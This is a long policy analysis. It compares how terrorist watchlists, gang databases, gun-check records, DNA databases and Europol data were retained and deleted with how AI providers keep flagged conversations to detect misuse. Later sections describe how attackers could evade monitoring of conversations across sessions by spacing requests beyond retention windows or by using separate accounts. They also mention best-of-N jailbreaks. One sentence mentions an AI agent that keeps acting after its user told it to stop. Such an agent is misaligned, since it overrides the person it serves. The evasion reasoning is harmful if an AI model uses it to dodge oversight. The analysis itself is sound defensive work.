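The 2007 audit reported that 45% of the records behind closed complaints needed changing or deleting. This earlier figure is also hard to interpret, because it counts people who should not have been listed together with people whose birth date was recorded wrongly.

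Americans on the no-fly list have somewhat stronger rights than other listed people. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the complaints procedure gave them no meaningful way to challenge their listing. The government then agreed to tell those who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list and, where possible, why. Nine people asked for this information during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had taken one of them off the no-fly list and had not finished the other eight cases.

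Even correcting a case of mistaken identity can mean adding the innocent person to another list. The Transportation Security Administration keeps a "Cleared List" of travellers it has confused with suspects, so that it won't stop them again. This helps them at the airport, but it also gives the government a permanent reason to keep their details.

GAO made 24 recommendations. In several, it asked agencies to set time limits for handling complaints or to check whether they met those limits. By August 2025 the agencies had completed one recommendation.

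### Ibrahim and the form filled in wrongly

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, spent years in court before she learned that she had been put on the no-fly list because of a clerical mistake. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form that asked him to tick the lists she should *not* be on, but he thought it asked for the lists she should be on.

On 2 January 2005 she arrived at San Francisco airport with her teenage daughter to fly home. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was able to fly the next day, but the government then revoked her student visa and never let her return, even for her own trial.

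Ibrahim sued in 2006. An appeals court twice revived her claims after a district court dismissed them. The agent discovered his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. At trial the government conceded that she was not a threat. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ruled that the government had violated her right to due process, and ordered it to trace and correct every record that came from the mistake. He compared a watchlist entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because the information spreads from one government database to another.

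Ibrahim's lawyers later asked for about $3.6 million in fees. Few wrongly listed people could fund a case like that, so the small number of successful lawsuits is poor evidence that such mistakes are rare. Asking the agent what he had meant would have revealed the mistake in her case within minutes. But nobody in the government had a reason to ask him, and Ibrahim could not point out an error on a form she had never seen.

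### Fikre and the unexplained removal

Removing someone from a watchlist may not settle the dispute if the government won't say why it listed them. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He says FBI agents there questioned him about his mosque in Portland, told him he was on the no-fly list, and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant, which he refused to do. He alleges that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request.

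Fikre sued in 2013, and the government took him off the list in 2016. It then argued that the court should dismiss the case because he had got what he wanted. An official declared that the government would not put him back on the list "based on the currently available information".

In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. A defendant who voluntarily stops doing something has to show that they won't resume it. The declaration did not show this, because it did not explain why the government had listed Fikre. If the government had listed him partly for attending a particular mosque, it could have listed him again for going back. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

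Most challenges have been less successful. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional claim by American citizens who had suffered long delays at the border and believed they were on the watchlist. The judges decided that such delays did not deprive the travelers of a constitutionally protected liberty.

### Prevent, a register of people reported for what they said

Britain's Prevent programme is closer to a flagged-query log, because it often collects reports about what people have said, written or looked up. Since 2015 the law has required schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to help stop people being drawn into terrorism. A teacher who is worried about a pupil's remarks can refer the child to Prevent even if nobody suspects a crime. Police assess the referral and may pass it to a panel, which can offer voluntary support such as mentoring.

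The Prevent programme received 6,817 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2023, and panels took on 645 of them, or about 9%. Staff sent some of the other people to mental health or other services and closed other cases without further action, so the remaining 91% were not all mistakes. Referrals rose to 8,778 in the year to March 2025.

Police generally keep the records for at least six years, including records of people they decided needed no help. In 2020 the High Court ruled in favour of a boy who had been referred when he was 11. The police had closed his case in 2016 but kept his details on several databases. The court found that they had no good reason to keep the details any longer, and that doing so breached data protection law and his right to private life.

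But Prevent has also closed cases too early. Teachers and others referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times between December 2019 and April 2021, first after he searched for material about school shootings on a school computer. Prevent closed the case each time. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. An official review concluded that Prevent should have kept his case open, and that staff had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology.

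This case can support keeping records, because three referrals together are more worrying than any one of them. But the authorities already had the information, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Longer retention would not have helped unless someone had read the referrals together and reached a different decision.

### The case for the lists

Defenders of watchlists can cite attacks by people who should have been listed. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 since early 2000, but did not ask for them to be put on a watchlist until August 2001, when they were already in the United States.

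On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before. The National Counterterrorism Center had a record of him, but nobody had nominated him to the watchlist. Afterwards, the government made it easier to list people.

The audits also support this argument. The inspector general reported in 2009 that the FBI had failed to list some suspects and had listed others late, and that several people with matching names tried to cross the US border while those names were missing from the list. About 53% of calls to the screening center up to May 2007 were confirmed matches, so the list alerted the authorities to tens of thousands of encounters with suspects. The inspector general did not report how many attacks this prevented.

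Removing people also has risks. The FBI put Omar Mateen on the watchlist while it investigated him in 2013 and took him off when it closed the case. In June 2016 he bought guns and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Staying on the list would not have barred him from buying the guns, but the FBI would have learned of the purchase.

It's hard to draw a general rule from Mateen's case. The FBI processed between 2,400 and 3,100 removals a year from 2006 to 2008, and very few people removed from the list are known to have attacked anyone. Keeping all of them listed indefinitely in the hope of catching one attacker would leave officers with thousands more alerts to check. Still, an official will be blamed for removing a future killer but probably not for leaving a harmless person on the list for five years, so agencies have a strong incentive to list people quickly and remove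 them slowly.

A misspelled name can let a terrorist through or send an innocent traveller to secondary screening, so accuracy matters to both sides of this debate. The State Department at first did not realise that Abdulmutallab had a valid US visa because someone had misspelled his name.

### What carries over to an AI log

An AI provider has the same incentive to remove people slowly, especially when victims' families can sue it for missing an attacker. If it deletes a flag only after someone decides that the user is harmless, it will probably build up a backlog as the FBI did. The screening center had 34 people for more than 700,000 records and could not keep up. Individual review would be even harder for a provider with millions of flags. Automatic deletion after a fixed period avoids this problem because no one has to decide, but it would also delete the records of a future attacker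 like Mateen.

In Ibrahim's case, Judge Alsup ordered the government to trace every record that came from the mistake. A provider would find it hard to follow a similar order unless it had recorded who received copies of each flag.

The 2007 audit also warns against treating tidy data as proof of accuracy. A provider could confirm that every score in its log matched the classifier's output without learning how many of the users were dangerous. It would also have to read a random sample of conversations from the whole log and judge whether the suspicion was justified. The screening center's experience with the no-fly list suggests that thoroughly reviewing the entries with the most serious consequences would be more useful than quickly checking every entry.

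Some of the watchlist's problems should be less common in an AI log. Providers flag accounts instead of matching names, so a user is unlikely to be confused with a stranger with the same name, though a relative might share the account or a thief might take it over. The consequences also differ, because a provider can close an account but can't stop someone from boarding a plane or entering a country. A provider also has less need for secrecy than an intelligence agency. The evidence is usually something the user typed, so the provider can often show the user which conversation led to a ban without exposing an informant, although a detailed explanation might help a real attacker avoid the classifier.

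That advantage lasts only as long as the provider keeps the text. Ibrahim's lawyers could prove the agent's mistake nine years later because the FBI still had the form, but Anthropic can keep its safety scores longer than the conversations they are based on.

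## Which registries have had deletion rules, and did the rules hold?

People often stay on the terrorist watchlist too long because removal depends on an official deciding to act. For some other registries, the law sets a deadline for deleting records or bans keeping certain people's data. The strictest of these rules gives the FBI 24 hours to destroy identifying details of approved gun buyers, and the FBI appears to have obeyed it since 2004. Police in California and Texas have broken a much looser rule. The European Union changed its law before Europol had to comply with an order to delete data.

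### Five years for police intelligence

The US regulation 28 CFR Part 23 covers criminal intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants. Police may add a person to one of these databases only if they reasonably suspect the person of involvement in a crime and the information is relevant to that crime (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). They must review each entry within its retention period, which can't exceed five years. If they keep an entry after a review, they must record who reviewed it, when, and why they kept it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

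Police forces across California share CalGang, a database of suspected gang members. Its managers, who came from the same forces that entered the names, adopted the federal rule voluntarily and enforced it themselves. Those forces were supposed to audit 330 of their own records a year, out of more than 150,000, and reported the results orally at meetings.

For *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor reviewed the records of 100 people whom four police agencies had listed in the database. The agencies lacked adequate evidence for listing 13 of them, and for 131 of the 563 reasons they had given. Sonoma County had listed one person partly for admitting to gang membership on arrival at the jail, but the jail's record of the interview shows that the person denied being in a gang. A search of the whole database found 42 people who had apparently been less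 than a year old when police entered them, including 28 listed for "admitting to being gang members".

CalGang's software was meant to delete a person's record after five years, but new evidence of gang membership restarted the five-year period. The records of 628 people had deletion dates later than the rule allowed, and 257 of those dates were more than a century away. Someone had typed the year 9992 into one record, so the software scheduled its deletion for 9997. A programming error had also kept three people in the database for seven to 13 years too long.

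The 628 people were less than half of one percent of the database, so the expiry rule apparently held much better than the rule on whom police could enter. Software can apply an expiry date if someone types it correctly, but reasonable suspicion requires judgment, and nobody independent checked the officers' decisions. The 13 unsupported listings don't give a statewide error rate, because the auditor looked at only four agencies and seven of the 13 came from Sonoma County.

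In 2017 California passed a law that put the state's justice department in charge of CalGang. The California Code of Regulations' *Audits of Records in a Shared Gang Database* now requires the system's administrator to audit randomly selected records at least three times a year and purge within 30 days any that fail. Older entries are exempt if they met the rules in force when police made them. Minors' records now expire after three years.

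The database has since shrunk by more than 90%. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2022* lists 24,031 records. The total fell to 19,146 in the 2023 report, 13,691 in 2024 and 9,948 in 2025. Expiry removed 15,940 records in the two years to September 2023. Over the same period, police granted only five of the 31 requests from people asking to be removed.

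Police were also adding far fewer people, with 1,956 new records in the year to September 2023. At that rate, a five-year limit would keep the total at about 9,800. A scandal probably contributed to the decline. After prosecutors charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying records, the city's police left CalGang and the state blocked access to their entries, according to LAist (2020). Those entries made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names then in the system.

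Texas has had trouble following the same federal rule. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence Database* (2025) found that the database still held records that police had not validated within five years. The state had already had a chance to fix the problem after an earlier audit.

### Twenty-four hours for gun buyers

Before selling a gun, a licensed American dealer generally has to request a background check from the FBI or a state agency. The law that created the national system required the FBI to destroy its records of approved sales but set no deadline. In 1998 the Justice Department proposed keeping them for 18 months. After objections it settled on six months, and in 2001 it reduced the limit to 90 days. Congress then cut it to 24 hours for any information identifying an approved buyer, starting in July 2004.

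The Justice Department once called 90 days the shortest practicable period for basic audits. The FBI later found that it could check the same share of decisions within a day, with the same statistical confidence, according to the Federal Register (2004). It had planned to increase its audit staff from nine to 19 to do so. An agency's estimate of how long it needs to keep records may therefore reflect its current practices more than what is possible.

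Before Congress acted, GAO's *Gun Control* (2002) examined how next-day deletion would affect the retrieval of guns sold to people barred from owning them. Sometimes the FBI approves a sale and later learns that the buyer was barred, for example because a court was slow to report a conviction. It then asks the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to get the gun back. The FBI started 235 such retrievals in the six months from July 2001, when it could keep records for up to 90 days. With next-day deletion, it could not have started 228 of them (97%), because it would have destroyed the records before the new information arrived.

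GAO also listed how long the FBI took to discover each mistake. These figures show how many of the 235 retrievals would still have been possible under different retention limits.

| Records kept for | Retrievals still possible |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 7 (3%) |
| 10 days | 53 (23%) |
| 30 days | 116 (49%) |
| 60 days | 192 (82%) |
| 80 days | 235 (100%) |

The FBI ran about 2.6 million checks in those six months, or roughly 11,400 for each gun retrieval that next-day deletion would have prevented. Whether that ratio justifies keeping the records longer depends on how one weighs the privacy of thousands of lawful buyers against retrieving one gun from someone barred from having it. No AI provider is known to have published a similar measurement for its records.

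The Justice Department replied that it could avoid the loss by keeping each dealer's identification number for 90 days. If a court reported a conviction late, the FBI could trace the sale to the dealer, who would still have the buyer's name on a paper form. GAO estimated that this would allow only about half of the 228 retrievals, because in the other half the FBI had discovered the mistake by linking the buyer to another purchase, which required the buyer's name.

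One man, for instance, bought a gun in September 2001 and tried to buy another in October. When the FBI checked him in October, it found a protection order from January that had not been in the database when it approved the September purchase. It recognised him as the September buyer only because it still had his name.

The department adopted its plan anyway when the 24-hour limit took effect. If GAO's estimate was right, the final rule would have prevented about 114 retrievals in those six months, or one for every 23,000 checks.

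GAO's study is a limited measure of harm. It counted the retrievals that the FBI started, but not how many guns the authorities recovered or crimes they prevented. It also could not show what a longer period would have caught, because the FBI purged records of approved sales after 80 days to stay within the 90-day limit. The FBI was still finding mistakes late in that period, including 18 between days 71 and 80.

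Next-day deletion would have blocked only about a tenth of all retrievals. The FBI started about 13,000 retrievals in the system's first three years, mainly because it had missed its three-day deadline for completing a check and the dealer had been free to complete the sale. It may keep records of these unresolved checks for up to 90 days, so next-day deletion would not have affected those retrievals.

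Early deletion has also made the system harder to audit from outside. In 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that it could not assess the accuracy of the FBI's approvals because the FBI had purged the buyers' details. However, the purge is good evidence that the FBI was obeying the rule.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI wanted to search its records of approved gun buyers for people barred from owning guns. The regulations did not list criminal investigations among the permitted uses. Government lawyers advised that the search was allowed as long as auditing the system was one of its genuine purposes, even though the more immediate purpose was to help investigate the attacks. Under the 24-hour deletion rule, most searches of this kind would find nothing.

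### The copies that remained

The 24-hour limit applies to the FBI's records, but gun dealers keep their own. In 2004, dealers had to keep the form for each sale for 20 years. When a dealer goes out of business, its forms go to the ATF. States that run their own checks may also keep records if state law authorises it.

Since 1979, Congress has barred the ATF from spending its funds to centralise dealers' records, to keep those forms from becoming a national registry. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) reports that two of the four ATF systems it reviewed had not always complied with the ban. One held records from closed dealers on a single ATF server. The other had contained data from a programme that broke the ban between 2007 and 2009. The ATF cancelled that programme in 2009 but did not delete the data until March 2016, during GAO's review.

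A third ATF system complied with the ban, but the ATF did not consistently follow its own deletion policy for it. The system recorded people who had bought several handguns within a few days, and the ATF was supposed to delete their names after two years if nobody had traced the guns. Until May 2016, the system held more than 10,000 names that the ATF had not deleted on time.

The argument over the ATF's records continues. In September 2026 the agency denied that its 1.4 billion firearm records were a registry, according to *ATF Contends 1.4 Billion Firearm Records Do Not Constitute a Gun Registry* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights website. A congressional committee examined the agency's record-keeping that November, according to *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts* (Knighton, 2026).

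### DNA from people who were never convicted

In 2001 police in Sheffield, England, arrested an 11-year-old boy known as S. for attempted robbery and a man named Michael Marper for harassing his partner. They took fingerprints and DNA from both. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. S. and Marper asked the police to destroy the data, but the police refused because the law let them keep it indefinitely.

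The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government that interferes with private life must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim.

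All 17 judges agreed that Britain's policy was disproportionate. The police could keep a suspect's DNA forever, whatever the suspect's age and however minor the suspected offence. People had little chance of getting their data removed, and no independent body reviewed the decision to keep it. The court was also concerned about stigma, because the police treated people presumed innocent the same as convicted criminals.

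In its defence, Britain told the court that DNA from unconvicted people had matched thousands of crime scenes, including in murder and rape cases. The judges accepted that the database helped the police, but noted that the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many had depended on keeping everyone's DNA indefinitely.

Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, police in England and Wales must now normally delete the DNA profile and fingerprints of anyone who isn't convicted. If the person was charged with a serious offence, police may keep the data for three years, and a court can add two more. Exceptions apply for national security and for people with earlier convictions. The act also created an independent Biometrics Commissioner to oversee the rules, and it bars police from keeping identifiable copies of profiles they must destroy.

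By the time the new rules took effect in October 2013, the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles and 1.6 million sets of fingerprints. In the following years, more than 60% of new DNA profiles from crime scenes still matched someone on the database. This match rate suggests the deletions did not badly damage the database, but it can't show how many crimes the missing profiles would have solved. In 2016 the commissioner reported that the police had lost biometric data on some terrorism suspects because they missed the deadlines for approving longer retention.

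### A peaceful protester on an extremism database

John Catt, a peace campaigner from Brighton, often attended demonstrations against a local arms factory. Some protesters there committed crimes, but no court ever convicted him of one. In 2010 he learned that a police database on "domestic extremism" mentioned him in 66 entries. Officers had recorded when he attended protests, what he looked like and that he liked to sketch the scene.

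The UK Supreme Court accepted in 2015 that the police could keep the entries. The European court disagreed in *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), applying the same test as in the DNA case. It found that the police had good reason to collect information about Catt, because the protests sometimes turned violent, but no pressing need to keep it. The police had no maximum retention period. Their guidance called for a review after six years, but the court saw little sign that anyone had properly reviewed his entries. The court also gave weight to the political opinions the entries revealed, which deserve special protection.

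The government argued that finding and removing Catt's data would be too much work, since his name was scattered through reports on many events. The judges rejected this because a government could otherwise build a database that was hard to edit, then use that as an excuse not to delete records.

The Catt ruling changed less than the DNA ruling did. The police deleted Catt's entries, and a new code of practice on police records followed in 2023. But Parliament did not set a fixed limit on how long police can keep this kind of intelligence, so its removal still depends on officers reviewing it.

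### The Europol order

Europol, the European Union's police agency, receives large sets of data from national police forces, such as the contents of seized phones. Its founding regulation allowed it to process data only on certain groups of people, including suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. A seized phone may contain details of many people outside these groups. Europol kept such data for years without sorting it. Press reports put the total at about four petabytes.

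The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 it concluded that Europol had still not set a suitable time limit, and ordered the agency to sort new data within six months and delete anything it could not link to one of the permitted groups. Europol had a year to do the same with data it already held.

Europol said that complex investigations often take longer than six months, and that the order would weaken its support for national police. The EU's governments and parliament were already negotiating a new regulation, which took effect in June 2022, about six months before the deadline for the old data. It gives Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, or three years in justified cases. Under certain conditions, it also lets the agency keep using older data that the order would have required it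 to delete.

The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to strike down the provisions on older data, arguing that they undermined its independence. In 2023 the court dismissed the case because the supervisor had no standing to bring it. It did not decide whether the provisions were valid.

### Which rules held

The table compares three safeguards across these registries: software that deletes records on schedule, a check by someone outside the organisation, and a legal ban on making or keeping extra copies.

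| Registry | Automatic deletion | Outside check | Ban on copies | Did the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalGang until 2016 | Yes, with faults | None regularly | None found | Expiry mostly; entry standard no |
| CalGang since 2017 | Yes | State justice department | None found | Expiry apparently yes |
| FBI records of approved gun buyers | Yes, within 24 hours | Inspector general and GAO | Yes | Apparently yes |
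| ATF copies of dealers' records | Not consistently | GAO, occasionally | Yes | Not always |
| British DNA from unconvicted people | Yes | Biometrics Commissioner | Yes | Largely |
| British extremism database | No | Courts, after a complaint | None found | No |
| Europol data with no link to crime | No | Data protection supervisor | None found | No, the EU changed the law |

The FBI's gun-buyer records and the British DNA database had all three safeguards. They also held data that was easy to sort, because an approved sale or an acquittal is a clear event from which software can time a deletion. Europol would have had to examine each file to find out who had no link to crime, and Catt's name appeared in reports about other people. So it is hard to tell how much of the first two registries' success came from the safeguards and how much from the type of data.

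The ATF's record suggests that a ban on copies is not enough by itself. The ban had applied since 1979, but the agency deleted the data that violated it only when auditors were checking. An outside regulator may not be enough either. Europol's supervisor could order deletion, but it could not stop legislators from changing the law.

Automatic deletion is the safeguard most closely associated with success in these cases, but faulty software can delete too much or too little. In January 2021, a program meant to clear expired data from Britain's Police National Computer wrongly deleted records of more than 200,000 offences, and engineers spent months recovering them. Texas has addressed the opposite problem by adding a report that alerts staff when its gang database fails to remove a record on time.

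## Can a provider catch misuse without keeping readable records?

A provider can partly do this for business customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that looks for patterns across many conversations without letting the provider's staff read them. Neither system covers consumer accounts, and neither announcement includes figures on how much misuse the system catches.

### Why a single message may not be enough

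Someone can prepare an attack by asking only questions that seem reasonable on their own. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a network administrator might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

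Linking conversations can therefore reduce false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning a break-in. In a given month, each attacker has an 80% chance of asking about each of three topics: the weakness, remote access and security tools. Every other user has a 1% chance of asking about each topic, and asking about one doesn't make them more likely to ask about the others.

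If the provider flagged everyone who asked about the weakness, it would flag 800 attackers and about a million harmless people. If it flagged only accounts that had asked all three questions, it would flag 512 attackers and about 100 harmless people.

In practice, people who ask one of these questions are more likely to ask the others. If 50,000 security professionals asked all three for their work, only about 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Flagging 50,000 harmless people is still far fewer than a million, but someone would have to work out which accounts belonged to professionals.

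Stolen accounts are also hard to spot from one message. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company has seen attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers. Each of a thief's requests may look ordinary, so the provider has to compare them with the account's normal activity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that keeps going after its user has told it to stop. Software can recognise this only if it still has the instruction when it checks the later actions.

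### What the other uses require

Providers also use records to recognise banned users who return, correct false flags and investigate incidents. A provider mainly needs an identifier such as a phone number, rather than old conversations, to recognise a banned user who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. But correcting a false flag requires the text of the conversation, at least until the review and any appeal are over.

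Investigating past misuse may be the hardest task to do without readable records. When a provider discovers a new jailbreak, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses and find out what the attackers obtained. Without the text, it can block future attempts but may never learn who succeeded before. It could store a digital fingerprint of each prompt instead, but an ordinary fingerprint matches only identical text, so a search would miss a prompt that differed by one word.

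### How long does the text need to last?

Anthropic argues that it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" to connect activity across sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic does not argue for 30 days in particular. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives figures for how detection improves with longer retention. GAO's study of gun sales did include figures of that kind, showing how many mistaken sales the FBI could still act on after 10, 30 or 60 days.

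The benefit of longer retention should depend on the kind of attack. An attacker with one account can stop the provider from linking two requests by waiting for it to delete the first before sending the second. In a best-of-N attack, which tries many versions of one request, making 300 attempts this way would take almost 25 years if the provider kept text for 30 days, and about ten months even if it kept text for only one day.

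An attacker with three revealing questions could get around a 30-day retention limit by spacing them out over two months. Getting around a two-year limit would take four years. Longer retention therefore helps mainly against patient attackers who need only a few answers. Someone who used a separate account for each question could avoid the wait, unless the provider linked the accounts.

### The dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI

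When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required data to be kept for at least 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts promised zero data retention. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

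Anthropic reports that customers generally understood the security argument, but that many still found it difficult to let the company hold their data because they would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies also face strict rules on who may read certain documents, so they wanted their own staff to review any flags.

In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But it still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

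On 19 August, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its rule. Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks.

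OpenAI began introducing its system in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective. Anthropic planned to start its rollout in the autumn. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications.

This temporary exception weakens Anthropic's claim that retention is essential, because the company now accepts the risk of going without it for some customers. However, Anthropic chooses which customers are eligible, still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic, and can withdraw the exception if it finds misuse.

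According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the original disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI as one about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the text and the provider to keep only the alert. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

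### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's software already checks each request from zero-retention customers as it arrives. Private Safety Processing adds a way to look back at earlier ones. Convective describes the steps, based on OpenAI's setup guide:

1. A classifier refers an exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
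3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy of the text.

Customers can also manage their own encryption keys, in which case OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the record.

Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert giving the risk's category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. OpenAI's staff see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

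OpenAI promises only that its staff can't read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* explains that the software has to decrypt and read conversations to find a pattern in them. A customer therefore has to trust that the software releases only the alert.

The first step could also make the system miss attacks, because a question about remote access may look too ordinary for the classifier to refer. If the system kept a random 1% (an invented figure) of the exchanges the classifier didn't refer, the chance of keeping all three questions in the earlier example would be one in a million. OpenAI could make the classifier refer more exchanges, but the system would then store more harmless text. The system could also record something about the other exchanges in its index, but that would make the index more revealing.

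In a second version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text on its own servers. It reserves the right to require this version from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI encrypts the logs and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". According to the August preview, customers control the keys to this text and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. If so, OpenAI might need the customer's help to read the text even when the law required a review.

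The exceptions to zero retention described earlier still apply. OpenAI's staff can review possible child abuse images, and the company can move a customer to Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged text in cases of severe risk.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system can store the monitoring data in the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer can control the encryption keys, decide who has access and log who opens the data. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long this window is.

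Flags go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. But customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that moved its data to its own storage without choosing automated review might still have Anthropic employees reading its flagged conversations.

The table compares the arrangements as the companies and Convective describe them.

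| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud account, if chosen | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI's servers |
| Who controls the keys | Customer, if chosen | Customer can add its own key | Customer |
| What the provider learns from a flag | Not specified in the announcement | Category and severity | Category and severity |
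| Who investigates | Customer's staff, if chosen | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| When the provider's staff can read text | Conditions not listed in the announcement | When the customer shares it; possible child abuse images | Same, and when the law requires it |

Reviews of flags could be more accurate if customers did them. A bank's security team can easily find out whether the employee who asked about remote access is paid to test the bank's defences, while an outside reviewer would find that much harder. Reviewers would need this information to separate the 512 attackers from the 50,000 professionals in the earlier example.

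Sending flags to the customer works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A criminal group could set up a company to buy access, and the flags would go to the criminals. OpenAI can respond because it receives the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's enforcement systems may provide a similar check, but the company doesn't explain in its announcement what it learns when the software flags a customer.

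A person also seems able to read the data in some circumstances. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group of large banks and other companies. He said eight of its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

### What can happen to the customer's copy

A business that chose zero retention to avoid leaving records may now have to store some itself. Under OpenAI's system, the business holds up to 30 days of flagged and sampled conversations. It could configure its storage as badly as some of the chatbot companies did, although a thief would also need the keys.

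Courts could also demand the customer's copy. If the customer were a bank, someone suing it could request its flagged conversations, and encryption would not protect them if the bank held the keys. It is less clear whether someone suing OpenAI or Anthropic could obtain them. In the New York Times case, OpenAI said that the order to preserve chats did not affect zero-retention customers because the company had never held their data. An opponent could now argue that a provider controls data if its software can retrieve and decrypt it. Neither company had addressed this question when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared.

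Under the new systems, the employer's security team, rather than an Anthropic reviewer, sees an employee's flag. The reviewer is usually a stranger with no power over the employee's career, but the security team may already keep files on staff it considers a risk, and can add the flag to them. An employee whom the software wrongly links to biological weapons might lose a promotion without learning why. No such case has been reported, but the construction blacklist shows how employers can act on a suspicion that a worker never gets to answer.

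### How the provider corrects a mistake it can't read

OpenAI's alert is an accusation even when it contains no text. An alert marking a hospital's account as a severe biological risk might lead OpenAI to restrict the account, and could damage the hospital if the alert leaked. OpenAI doesn't say in its preview how long it keeps these alerts. If it keeps them for more than 30 days, they could outlast the conversations needed to check them, as Anthropic's safety scores already can.

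OpenAI also describes safety alerts about AI agents in its developer documentation, though it is unclear whether Private Safety Processing uses the same format. Each alert has a type, such as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer", an identifier for the request, and a field for the reason. That field is blank for zero-retention requests, so a customer that wanted to know what had happened would have to find the request in its own logs, if it kept any.

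A customer can appeal by showing OpenAI the conversation. A software company can easily do this when a programmer has asked an odd question, but a law firm might be unable to share a client's privileged documents, even if they would clear the firm. Some of the customers who most need privacy may therefore find it hardest to correct a mistake.

The provider also learns less about its errors. If its staff can read only the conversations that customers share, they will mostly see disputed flags, which are not a representative sample. The provider could ask customers to mark each flag as correct or false without sending any text. This would give it an estimate of the share of flags that are correct, but a customer misusing the model could mark every flag as false.

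Gogia said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it. He thinks such a system can be built, but that verifying what happened is harder. When the two systems were announced, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

### Could consumer chats be monitored this way?

Neither system protects the people whose flagged conversations Anthropic may keep for two years. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention to users of its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. These users have no security team to review a flag, and a suspect who held the only copy of a conversation could delete it. In a consumer version, the provider would therefore probably have to keep the text, in a form its staff could not read.

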